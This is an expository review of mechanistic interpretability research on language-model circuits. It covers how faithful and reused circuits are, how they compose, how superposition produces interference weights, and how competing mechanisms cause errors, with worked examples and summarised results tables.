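The mixed circuit was at least as faithful to each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism.

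Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They counted a failure when the circuit did worse than the second variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants:

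- both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs
- only one did in 86 pairs
- neither did in 7 pairs

The 7 pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way failures are less clear, because a harder variant of a task may use the same mechanism with extra edges. In the copying study, for example, Pythia-1.4B's circuits for rare tokens scored 92% on common ones, while its circuits for common tokens scored only 72% on rare ones. The researchers attributed this difference to the rare-token circuits being larger.

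To separate mixed mechanisms automatically, Rai and colleagues add a step before circuit discovery:

1. Calculate every edge's EAP-IG score for each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that contains 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Find a separate circuit for each group.

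On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small, the method formed seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed in both directions, all the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping. The circuits from these groups clearly specialised in different variants in four of the seven pairs, and weakly in a fifth. Circuits from random groups showed a boundary in two pairs.

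For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. In these single-task tests, the researchers also gave the algorithm the number of variants to look for, which they would not know for a new dataset. They treat the groups as hypotheses to be tested.

### Is there such a thing as "the" circuit?

Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop looking for a single circuit and treat each circuit they find as one of many valid versions. The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) defend a similar view in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. If some jurors had stayed at home, others would have done their work. On this view, several combinations of mechanisms can each be enough for a task, so none is indispensable.

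The other two studies allow for a less radical conclusion. A model may have one mechanism that looks like many because researchers describe it edge by edge and the search picks arbitrarily among equivalent edges. Or a dataset may contain several kinds of prompt, each with its own circuit. These explanations can all be true of the same model, but they predict different results:

| Explanation | What experiments should find |
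|---|---|
| Several complete mechanisms work side by side | Removing either one leaves the behaviour intact, and removing both destroys it |
| One mechanism, with an arbitrary choice of edges | Edges found in most searches form a working circuit, and internal values can be exchanged between prompts |
| A dataset that mixes mechanisms | Circuits fail on other groups' prompts, and repeated searches within one group agree |

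The copying study supports the second explanation for its task. Mixed prompts can't be the only cause of differing circuits, because all the study's prompts had the same structure, yet in Pythia-1.4B only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches for the same frequency band. A coarser description would hide this variation. Keeping every outgoing edge of each node in the common core, instead of only the edges ACDC had selected, raised measured accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. This coarser test doesn't show whether the selected edges were the right ones.

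The first explanation needs to be tested on the full model, because a circuit that works with everything else set to zero may not be what the model normally uses. Chen and colleagues report a partial version of this test. When they removed the first of their two IOI circuits, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, although the model still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the second circuit were a complete and independent alternative, the model should have kept working.

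That result still has two possible causes. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both circuits, or other parts of the model may disrupt the second circuit once the first is gone. The search also favoured circuits whose removal damages the model. A clearer test would be to remove only the 1,062 edges that the first circuit doesn't share with the second. If the model still chose the right name, and failed only after losing the second circuit as well, that would be good evidence for two working mechanisms.

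## Do different tasks share circuit parts, and can circuits be combined?

One task can have several circuits, and one component, such as an induction head, can belong to the circuits of several tasks. Such an overlap can mean two very different things:

- The component does a general job, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, and several tasks need that job. A researcher who has understood the component once can use that knowledge for every task, and may be able to predict how the model handles a new task that combines familiar jobs.
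- Almost everything the model does depends on the component, much as every program on a computer depends on the power supply. Finding it in a circuit then reveals little about the task.

These explanations predict different results. A component with a general function should do the same thing in every task that requires that function, and should be absent from the circuits for other tasks. A component that all text depends on should appear in the circuits for unrelated tasks, and ablating it should impair performance on all of them. A model can contain both kinds of component.

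### How much overlap is there by chance?

Large circuits overlap by chance even when they are unrelated. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction p of the nodes share p² of the nodes on average and together cover 2p − p². Their expected Jaccard index is therefore about p/(2 − p), which is 0.05 for circuits with a tenth of the nodes and 0.33 for circuits with half of them.

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, made this comparison for circuits of individual weights in GPT-2. Each circuit contained 5% of the weights, and the tasks ranged from grammar to questions about attitudes to risk. Between 13% and 18% of the weights in one circuit also belonged to another, compared with 5% for a random circuit.

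### Indirect objects and coloured objects

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task that looks quite different. Each prompt gives a solved example, then lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must name the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small did this task poorly, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

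They used path patching on both tasks and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage:

| Step | IOI | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | duplicate token and induction heads | mostly the same heads |
| Guide the mover heads | inhibition heads signal which name to avoid | content gatherer heads signal which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | mover heads | mostly the same heads |
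| Lower a wrong answer | one negative mover head | almost no effect |

The two circuits had 32 heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) were in both. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of heads of the same sizes would share about two.

Tasks with different steps overlapped much less. Of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit, three were also in the IOI circuit and four in the coloured-objects circuit. Of the 16 components in a circuit for naming a country's capital, four were in both the IOI and coloured-objects circuits. All four were mover heads, which also copy out the answer in the capitals task. This pattern fits the idea that components do general jobs, because the tasks share the heads for the steps they have in common.

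The 78% figure covers only attention heads. The researchers let all MLP blocks recompute while tracing the two main circuits, so the figure doesn't show whether both tasks depend on the same MLP blocks.

Merullo and colleagues also tested the shared account with an intervention. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all three colours and so gave no useful signal. If the mover heads work as they do in IOI, they should choose the right colour once the inhibition heads mark the wrong ones. The intervention therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

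| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The higher accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The mover heads' response is stronger evidence, because the intervention didn't change them directly. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and their contribution to the right answer's logit roughly tripled. The IOI circuit predicts both changes, so inhibition heads seem to affect mover heads in the same way in both tasks.

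The overlap was weaker in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the logits for each task, which covers only the last step of the circuit. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Five of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still behaved the same way on the colour task, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover head, but other heads had larger effects on that task. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more paths through it, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads. If that is right, knowledge about types of head carries over between tasks in a large model, but a researcher still has to find out which heads a new task uses.

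### Consistency, necessity and specificity

Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks that they expected to need similar steps. Li and Subramani studied a more varied set of six: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and the easy and challenge parts of the ARC science questions. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The main results come from this procedure:

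1. For each of 1,000 examples, score every node with a gradient method (EAP-IG or RelP) and keep the top 10%.
2. Define the task's circuit as all the nodes that appear in at least half of these example circuits.
3. Set the circuit's nodes to zero and measure accuracy on 200 other examples.

Li and Subramani then calculate three quantities:

- reuse = the average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit
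- necessity = (accuracy after ablating a control − accuracy after ablating the circuit) / normal accuracy
- specificity gap = fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average fall from ablating the other five circuits

Reuse measures consistency. The control is a random set of nodes from outside the circuit, with the same number of each type.

Suppose that three examples have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. The task's circuit is {a, b, c}, and reuse is the average of 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4, or 67%. Suppose also that accuracy is normally 90%, but falls to 60% when the control is ablated and to 15% when the circuit is ablated. Necessity is then (60 − 15)/90 = 0.5. Ablating the circuit lowers accuracy by 75 points, so if ablating the other circuits lowers it by 70 points on average, the specificity gap is 5 points.

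| Measurement | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

A task's component circuit contains almost the same heads and MLP blocks across examples, but it is hardly specific to that task, since ablating another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. The RelP gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the Llama and Qwen models it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

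Circuits made of individual MLP neurons show the opposite pattern. Ablating a task's own neurons hurts performance on that task much more than ablating another task's neurons, but very few neurons recur across examples. Ablating with average values instead of zeros gave similar results for both kinds of circuit.

Some tasks were exceptions to these averages. For Boolean expressions, the components recurred reliably, but necessity was low for both components and neurons, so a consistent circuit isn't always a necessary one. Ablating the IOI neuron circuit also left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

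Requiring a component to appear in more examples lowers reuse. Under EAP-IG, average reuse was 60.8% when a component had to appear in 85% of the example circuits, and 38.5% when it had to appear in all of them. For neurons, reuse was below 2% even at a 75% threshold.

### Why do so few neurons recur?

A test on Gemma-2-2B suggests one reason. When Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with learned features, average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and at least 91% for components. The specificity gap was almost the same for features and neurons, but the feature circuits were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

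On IOI, ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top 10% of features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Two examples with a low reuse score could therefore still share a mechanism, because they could go through the same steps with different features.

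High reuse can be misleading too, because a set of components can recur reliably before the model is able to do the task. In OLMo-2-1B, whose developers released checkpoints from training, reuse was highest during the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens and then declined. During that early period, the model still scored near chance on addition, ARC and the colour questions.

### The shared core

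The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. If EAP-IG produces similar circuits for two tasks, the similarity may come from a bias in the method.

One such preference is for MLP blocks. They make up 93.5% of the average EAP-IG circuit in Gemma-2-2B and 98.5% in its instruction-tuned version. Each model has only 26 MLP blocks. In the instruction-tuned model, a typical task circuit has about 23 components, nearly all MLP blocks. Two circuits share 20 or 21 of them, but choosing 23 of the 26 blocks at random for each task would give an overlap of about 20. So the Gemma circuits overlap heavily simply because each one contains nearly every MLP block.

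The circuits' size also affects the ablation results. Removing 23 of 26 MLP blocks would probably ruin any task, so a specificity gap near zero is unsurprising. The necessity score also lacks a control with the same composition as the circuit, because only about three MLP blocks remain outside it.

In Llama-3.2-3B, circuits for different tasks overlap more than expected by chance. Two task circuits share about 30 of their roughly 58 components, whereas random circuits with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks would share about 16. All six circuits share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Random circuits of the same composition would share about three MLP blocks and no heads.

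Li and Subramani examined where the three heads attend from the last token, using 16 prompts per task:

| Head | Attention to the start-of-text token | Attention to the body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 10 | 76% | 10% |
| Layer 9, head 21 | 42% | 39% |
| Layer 15, head 18 | 14% | 74% |

The head in layer 4 is an attention sink, meaning it puts most of its attention on the start-of-text token, which contains no information about the task. The head in layer 15 looks more like a general-purpose part. It gave 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the truth values in Boolean expressions and 47% to the names in IOI. The head in layer 9 attended to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions more than most heads did. These observations show where the heads attend, but no intervention was done to show what they do with the information. Li and Subramani left the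 14 MLP blocks for later work.

If general-purpose parts hide the specific ones, removing the overlap should make a circuit more specific. Li and Subramani tested this by separating the components shared by each pair of circuits from those in only one, this time including only components that appeared in every example. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the part exclusive to one task generally harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, as ablating its exclusive part reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

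This result is a problem for interventions that change whole components, because editing an MLP block to correct one fact may affect many other tasks. Li and Subramani think the problem applies less to methods that change a particular direction in the residual stream. They also point out that reuse could help a model generalise, in which case the shared core is worth studying for its own sake. They tested models with at most 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks required long or multi-step answers.

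### Do grammar tasks share a circuit?

Some neuroscientists argue that the brain has a language network separate from the regions used for reasoning and knowledge. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). They compared ten main tasks. Five were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word, and five were functional, such as IOI, greater-than and naming a capital city.

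For each task, the researchers took the smallest set of top EAP-IG edges that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. These circuits had about 0.7% to 3% of the model's edges. The researchers then measured how much each pair of circuits overlapped and how faithful each circuit was on the other task's prompts.

| Pair of tasks | Median edge overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
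| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the direction |

Random circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of about 0.01, and most of the measured overlaps are well above that. They don't show a common grammar circuit, though, because formal tasks overlap with each other only slightly more than with functional ones. Tasks with similar steps overlap most. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43. IOI, coloured objects and tracking which box holds an object averaged 0.27, so the similarity that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium also appears in much larger models.

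Every circuit contained every MLP block, and almost all the edges common to all the circuits ran between MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". Leaving it out at least halved each circuit's size but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Different tasks evidently use the same MLP blocks through different edges. Two circuits can therefore look much more alike when compared by nodes than by edges.

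The language in the prompts doesn't seem to explain the remaining overlap either. In Llama-3 8B, the researchers added two tasks without ordinary sentences: arithmetic and repeating the last of four random tokens. These tasks' overlap with the formal tasks still averaged 0.09.

The circuits' faithfulness on other tasks gave better evidence of a division between formal and functional tasks. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one cluster, separate from the functional ones. The same division appeared when they used nodes or neurons instead of edges. But the faithfulness scores were low, with a typical formal circuit recovering only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task.

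Edge overlap and faithfulness can disagree because circuits with different edges can have interchangeable effects, as the study of copying circuits in Pythia found. Counting shared edges may therefore miss a shared mechanism. It can also overstate how much the circuits share if the same edges carry different information in each.

### Joining two circuits

A stronger test of reuse is to put parts together and see what they do. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this in a small transformer that they trained to edit strings of symbols. It had about 58 million parameters, with six layers to read the input and six to write the output. The prompt names an operation and gives one or two strings. Six of the ten operations change a single string:

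| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The other four join two strings in either order, or delete one of them.

The researchers trained a mask over individual values in the attention and MLP outputs to find a circuit for each operation. The circuits worked well on their own operations, and some also worked on simpler operations. For example, the repeat circuit copied a string correctly 90% of the time. The copy circuit couldn't repeat a string, although a model could in principle repeat a string by copying it twice.

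Overlap again predicted function poorly. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The reverse, swap and shift circuits overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but they did worse on each other's operations than several pairs with less overlap. The reverse circuit got only 1% of swaps right.

To combine two circuits, Mondorf and colleagues took their set union, which keeps every node that belongs to either one. All other nodes receive their average values from the first circuit's task, so the order of the two circuits can affect the result. These are some of the accuracies, with the separate scores of the two circuits in brackets:

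| Union | Improved operation | Damaged operation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo: 78% (6%, 0%) | Copy: 80% (90%, 0%) |
| Swap and reverse | Shift: 33% (7%, 0%) | Reverse: 45% (27%, 96%) |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse: 56% (27%, 12%) | Repeat: 0% (0%, 86%) |
| Reverse and echo | Shift: 15% (0%, 0%) | Echo: 6% (0%, 93%) |
| Shift and echo | Copy: 94% (16%, 83%) | Shift: 56% (95%, 0%) |

Several unions could do things that neither circuit could do separately. The best example is the union of the repeat and reverse circuits, which could perform the echo task. But the table also shows large losses. Adding the swap circuit to the repeat circuit completely removed the ability to repeat, even though the union contained every node of the repeat circuit. A circuit depends on what the rest of the network does, so adding nodes can break it.

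The gains are also hard to explain as composition. Repeating A B and then reversing the result gives B A B A, whereas echoing A B gives A B B. Even a perfect understanding of the repeat and reverse circuits would give no obvious reason to expect an echo. The full model could already echo, and the union may have restored enough of the network to recover that ability. Mondorf and colleagues suggest instead that the union moves the network's internal values towards those of another operation it has learned. Adding the same number of random nodes to the repeat circuit would help to test whether the gains depend on the reverse circuit's nodes in particular.

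Composition ordinarily means doing one operation and then another, as in "reverse echo A B C". The base model's training data included such prompts, but each test set for the unions contained only one kind of operation, so the experiment didn't test whether joining the reverse and echo circuits lets the network reverse an echoed string.

Mondorf and colleagues left larger models to future work. Rai and colleagues found a mixed circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that is close to the union of the separate circuits for addition and entity binding. But they found it using a mix of addition prompts and entity-binding prompts, none of which required both tasks. To make and test a prediction about a combined task, researchers would have to start from circuits found separately and use prompts that require both tasks.

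## How do circuits interfere with one another?

Circuits can interfere with one another in two ways. Cross-talk happens when two circuits use overlapping directions in the residual stream, so that activity in one changes the other's input, even if their tasks are unrelated. Competition happens when two mechanisms promote different answers for the same prediction. Cross-talk arises because the residual stream has too few dimensions to keep every circuit separate, but competition could occur however many dimensions it had.

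### Three features in two dimensions

A model that stores more features than it has dimensions must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) was the first to demonstrate it in trained networks. Two directions overlap if their dot product isn't zero. The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
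- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair of feature directions has a dot product of −0.5. Active features add their directions to the stream. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stream with that feature's direction.

| Active features | Stream | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
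| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer applies a ReLU, the negative readings become zero and the first row is exactly right. The ReLU doesn't fix the second row, where A and B both appear at half strength, or the third, where all three features disappear.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls the error alternating interference when one feature is active and simultaneous interference when several are. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the first is roughly proportional to p and the second to p². Overlap therefore does little harm when features are rare. If p is 1%, for example, exactly one of the three features is active on 2.9% of tokens, and two or more are active on only 0.03%.

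A positive dot product between two features is more harmful than a negative one, because it makes an inactive feature look active and a ReLU lets the false reading through. One network in *Toy Models of Superposition* learned to prevent this by using a second neuron to strongly inhibit the feature that overlap would have falsely raised. This made the feature's reading negative, so the ReLU removed it.

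Overlap can even be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that when features tend to occur together, a model can arrange their directions so that each feature makes the other easier to read. This was especially common when the model had very few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

### Why connections inherit the overlap

Suppose feature i writes the direction dᵢ into the stream, and a later feature or logit j reads along the direction rⱼ. If feature i has strength aᵢ, its direct effect on j is aᵢ(rⱼ · dᵢ). The connection between them therefore has a fixed strength:

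- vⱼᵢ = rⱼ · dᵢ

Researchers call the strength of the connection between a component that writes to the residual stream and one that reads from it a virtual weight, because the model never stores it as a separate number. With n writers and n readers there are n² virtual weights, but they all depend on 2n directions, one for each writer and reader. Training can't adjust one virtual weight without moving a direction that many others share.

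In the example above, suppose A, B and C should each connect only to their own reader, with a strength of 1. The two-dimensional stream gives the three intended connections, but also six unwanted ones with a strength of −0.5.

More generally, if n one-to-one connections of strength 1 pass through d dimensions, the squares of all n² virtual weights must add up to at least n²/d. The intended connections contribute only n to that total, and unwanted connections make up the rest. With 4,096 features and 256 dimensions, there are 16.8 million unwanted connections, each weak, with a root-mean-square strength of at least 0.06.

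### Interference weights in a one-layer model

An interference weight is a virtual weight that results from overlap and is useless or harmful to the model. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah and colleagues, 2025) studied such weights in a network built for the purpose. Turner, Wu and Batson then looked for them in a language model trained on English text and code (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026).

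The model has one layer, 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. Researchers at Anthropic replaced its MLP block with a transcoder, a learned substitute made of 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

In one example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits raises "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E", although no single path ranks it first. The direct path favours " Mrs", attention favours "ely" and the MLP block favours "ATION", but "E" is the only token that all three raise fairly strongly.

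Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities. For a weight w that acts directly on a token's logit, it is the average of this quantity:

- ½ p(1 − p)(sw)²

Here s is the strength of the source and p is the token's probability. If sw is 2, the result is 0.42 when p is 0.3 but only 0.000002 when p is one in a million. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it raises a token that other paths make very improbable.

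A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when that weight is removed. In the example with p at 0.3, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.70 when the token is the right answer and lowers it by 0.30 when it is wrong, so the weight is helpful overall if the token is right more than 15% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and harm on others, so the researchers needed a billion tokens to estimate the averages for a random sample of 7,765 weights.

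In that sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average and about 13% had no effect. The remaining 40% or so were harmful, though many of the averages were too close to zero to be sure of their sign. By this definition, roughly half of the weights are interference, but they do little damage. The helpful weights' total score was about 13 times that of the harmful ones. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

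The researchers then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective:

| Share removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

A rise of 0.01 means the probability of the right token falls by about 1% on average. Removing 99% of the weights, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters, did serious damage.

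This procedure removes weak weights, whether or not they are harmful, so it was unlikely to improve the model much. Removing the harmful weights might improve it more. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used a learned ranking to filter interference weights out of Olah and colleagues' toy network, and the loss fell below that of the unfiltered network. Nobody has shown this in the one-layer language model, because measuring how helpful each of its weights is would take too much compute.

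Large virtual weights sometimes indicate what a feature does. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of French words has its largest weights to Arabic script, and a feature for line breaks seems to depend mostly on token position. Position information also reaches the line-break feature through attention, with the opposite sign, so the two inputs almost cancel. Sorting by effectiveness helps in such cases but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

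The scores also don't prove that overlap caused a weight, even when they identify the weight as irrelevant or harmful. Overlap is a convincing explanation for the connection between "IN" and "utions", because nothing in the training data would make that connection large if training could set it independently.

### When faulty mechanisms outweigh sound ones

Competition is easiest to see where a model makes a mistake even though some of its parts produce the right answer. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studies such mistakes in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to close the brackets in lines of code such as "print(str(str(523", which needs three closing parentheses. Each model has single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so it only has to choose among four tokens. All seven models were perfect when the answer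 was one or two, but most did badly on three and four. The four GPT-2 models never got four right.

The researchers converted the output of each attention head and MLP neuron into logits and checked which of the four answer tokens it raised most. They called a mechanism sound if its component was at least 70% accurate for more than one of the four answers, and faulty otherwise. In CodeLlama-7B, 34 of 1,024 heads reached 70% for at least one answer, but only seven did so for more than one. One head in layer 30 was almost perfect on all four and more accurate than the whole model, which averaged 96%.

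Components can be faulty in different ways. A head that always favours two parentheses is perfect on one type of prompt and wrong on the other three. Neurons are further limited because each one writes along a single direction and can change only the sign and strength. One neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama promotes the token for one parenthesis when its value is negative and the tokens for three and four when it is positive, so it can't promote "four" without also promoting "three".

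If a model makes errors because other mechanisms outweigh its sound ones, strengthening the sound ones should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by how many answers they handled and how reliably they raised the right token, then multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. With up to 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on all four answers, except GPT-2 small on four parentheses. The researchers couldn't explain why the method failed there, even though GPT-2 small had as many accurate heads for this answer as GPT-2 Medium, where it worked.

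| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General coding, CodeLlama-7B | 30.5% | 29.9% |
| General coding, Llama 2 7B | 11.6% | 17.1% |
| General coding, Pythia-6.9B | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Multiplication, Pythia-6.9B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Multiplication, Llama 3 8B | 74.1% | 80.1% |

The coding tests used the 20 best heads from the parentheses task, and the multiplication tests used 30 heads chosen for arithmetic. Strengthening these heads did little harm elsewhere.

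Strengthening the heads of a circuit found by activation patching was less reliable. It worked about as well in models with more than a billion parameters but failed in smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening the ten best-ranked heads gave almost perfect accuracy, but adding five circuit heads from earlier token positions reduced accuracy to 4%. Although such heads can be necessary at their normal strength, they prepare information for later heads, which may not work properly when the signal is stronger than usual.

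These results fit the idea that faulty mechanisms outweigh sound ones, but they don't test it directly, because amplifying a head that writes the right token would raise that token's logit regardless of what caused the error. Weakening the faulty components would be a better test. Rai and colleagues concede that their artificial prompts may exaggerate the gains.

### Copying a word instead of finding its opposite

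*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict in small models trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Given 'The opposite of "men" is', a model should answer "women", but in some languages it repeats "men". The researchers traced these answers to two groups of features. One group represents men and women together and leads to the right answer, while the other copies "men" from the prompt.

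Where the models failed, the men-and-women group was usually weak or missing. In Arabic, it was missing from the model trained on 90% English text, but present in models whose training text was half English or less. When the researchers strengthened the men-and-women group and weakened the copying group, the models correctly answered every example they had previously failed.

This shows that the two groups of features can control the answer, but it doesn't show that competition between them caused the errors. The researchers tried multiplying the features' basic directions by various amounts, up to 30, and chose the amounts that worked best. For Arabic, adding the missing group was enough to correct the answer, so that error may have occurred because training never fully developed the circuit and the model fell back on copying.

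### A circuit that the rest of the model overrules

The evidence of competition is clearer in a protein model, because researchers tested one circuit with and without the rest of the network. ESM2-8M is a six-layer transformer with 8 million parameters that predicts hidden amino acids in a protein. Most proteins start with the amino acid methionine. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found that the model predicts methionine at a hidden first position almost regardless of the sequence, even for proteins that start with a different amino acid.

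The amino acid methionine was the top prediction for 57 of 63 varied sequences. The other six each repeated a single amino acid, and methionine was the second prediction for those. To see why, the researchers hid the first position and followed it with a growing chain of the amino acid alanine. The logit for methionine hardly changed, but the logit for alanine rose with every addition and exceeded methionine's after nine or ten. When the researchers hid parts of a long alanine chain instead, alanine's logit fell and methionine became the top prediction again.

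They then isolated the methionine circuit and tested it at the first position and at later positions in the protein. They also removed the position information that the model applies to its attention queries and keys.

| Version | Predicts methionine at the first position | Predicts methionine at later positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 100% | 0% |
| Full model without position information | 100% | 0% |
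| Isolated circuit | 100% | 41% |
| Isolated circuit without position information | 100% | 100% |

The isolated circuit can partly tell the first position from later ones, but it still predicts methionine far too often, which the full model doesn't do. Jedryszek and Crook conclude that other circuits in the full model, which respond to the surrounding sequence, produce stronger signals at later positions. They haven't identified those circuits, and removing the rest of the network could also have changed the methionine circuit's inputs.

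The experiment reveals a weakness in the usual test of faithfulness. This circuit matches the model perfectly when tested only at the first position, where the model shows the behaviour. The 41% appears only on inputs where the model doesn't show the behaviour.

### Skills that work alone but not together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies interference between skills added separately to a model. Each skill is a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned vectors placed in front of the input, and the model's weights stay fixed. The skills are therefore not circuits, but they all work through the same network. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps the digits in each neighbouring pair, which turns that result into 66747328. Other skills edit the name or total in a record.

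In one experiment, models received two skills followed by a single input and had to produce the combined result. Across seven combinations of task and model, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, average accuracy was between 0.9% and 7.6%. When the model applied the first skill, wrote out the result and then applied the second skill in a separate call, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. The separate calls give the model extra computation and a written intermediate answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interference.

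Other tests narrowed down the causes:

- An empty gap of 20 positions between a digit skill and its input was enough to suppress the skill in 63 of 66 cases.
- After the researchers trained the skills to tolerate insertions, a second skill still suppressed the first. In two of four models, a random block of the same length and size usually did not.
- Skills combined well with operations that the model already knew and that had been present during the skill's training, with a median accuracy of 100%.
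- Training a skill next to another one raised their median combined accuracy to 98.0% and 95.3% in two models. Replacing the partner with a separately trained version of the same skill reduced it to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every replacement was at least 90% accurate alone.

Two blocks can do the same job and still affect their neighbours differently, so knowing what a skill does isn't enough to predict what it will combine with. Repairing a combination can also damage the individual skills in it. Adjusting one skill using eight examples of the combined task reduced the median accuracy of that skill when used alone to between 0.9% and 23.0%. Training on the original task at the same time mostly prevented this.

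They also looked for the cause inside the models:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy in an internal state from a run that works, at a site chosen for each case | accuracy rose by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases |
| Use the same site for every case in a model | better than every control in 7 of 39 cases |
| Replace the activity that seemed to carry the skill with its average | no change in 32 of 32 cases |
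| Push the internal state in a chosen direction | no case restored |
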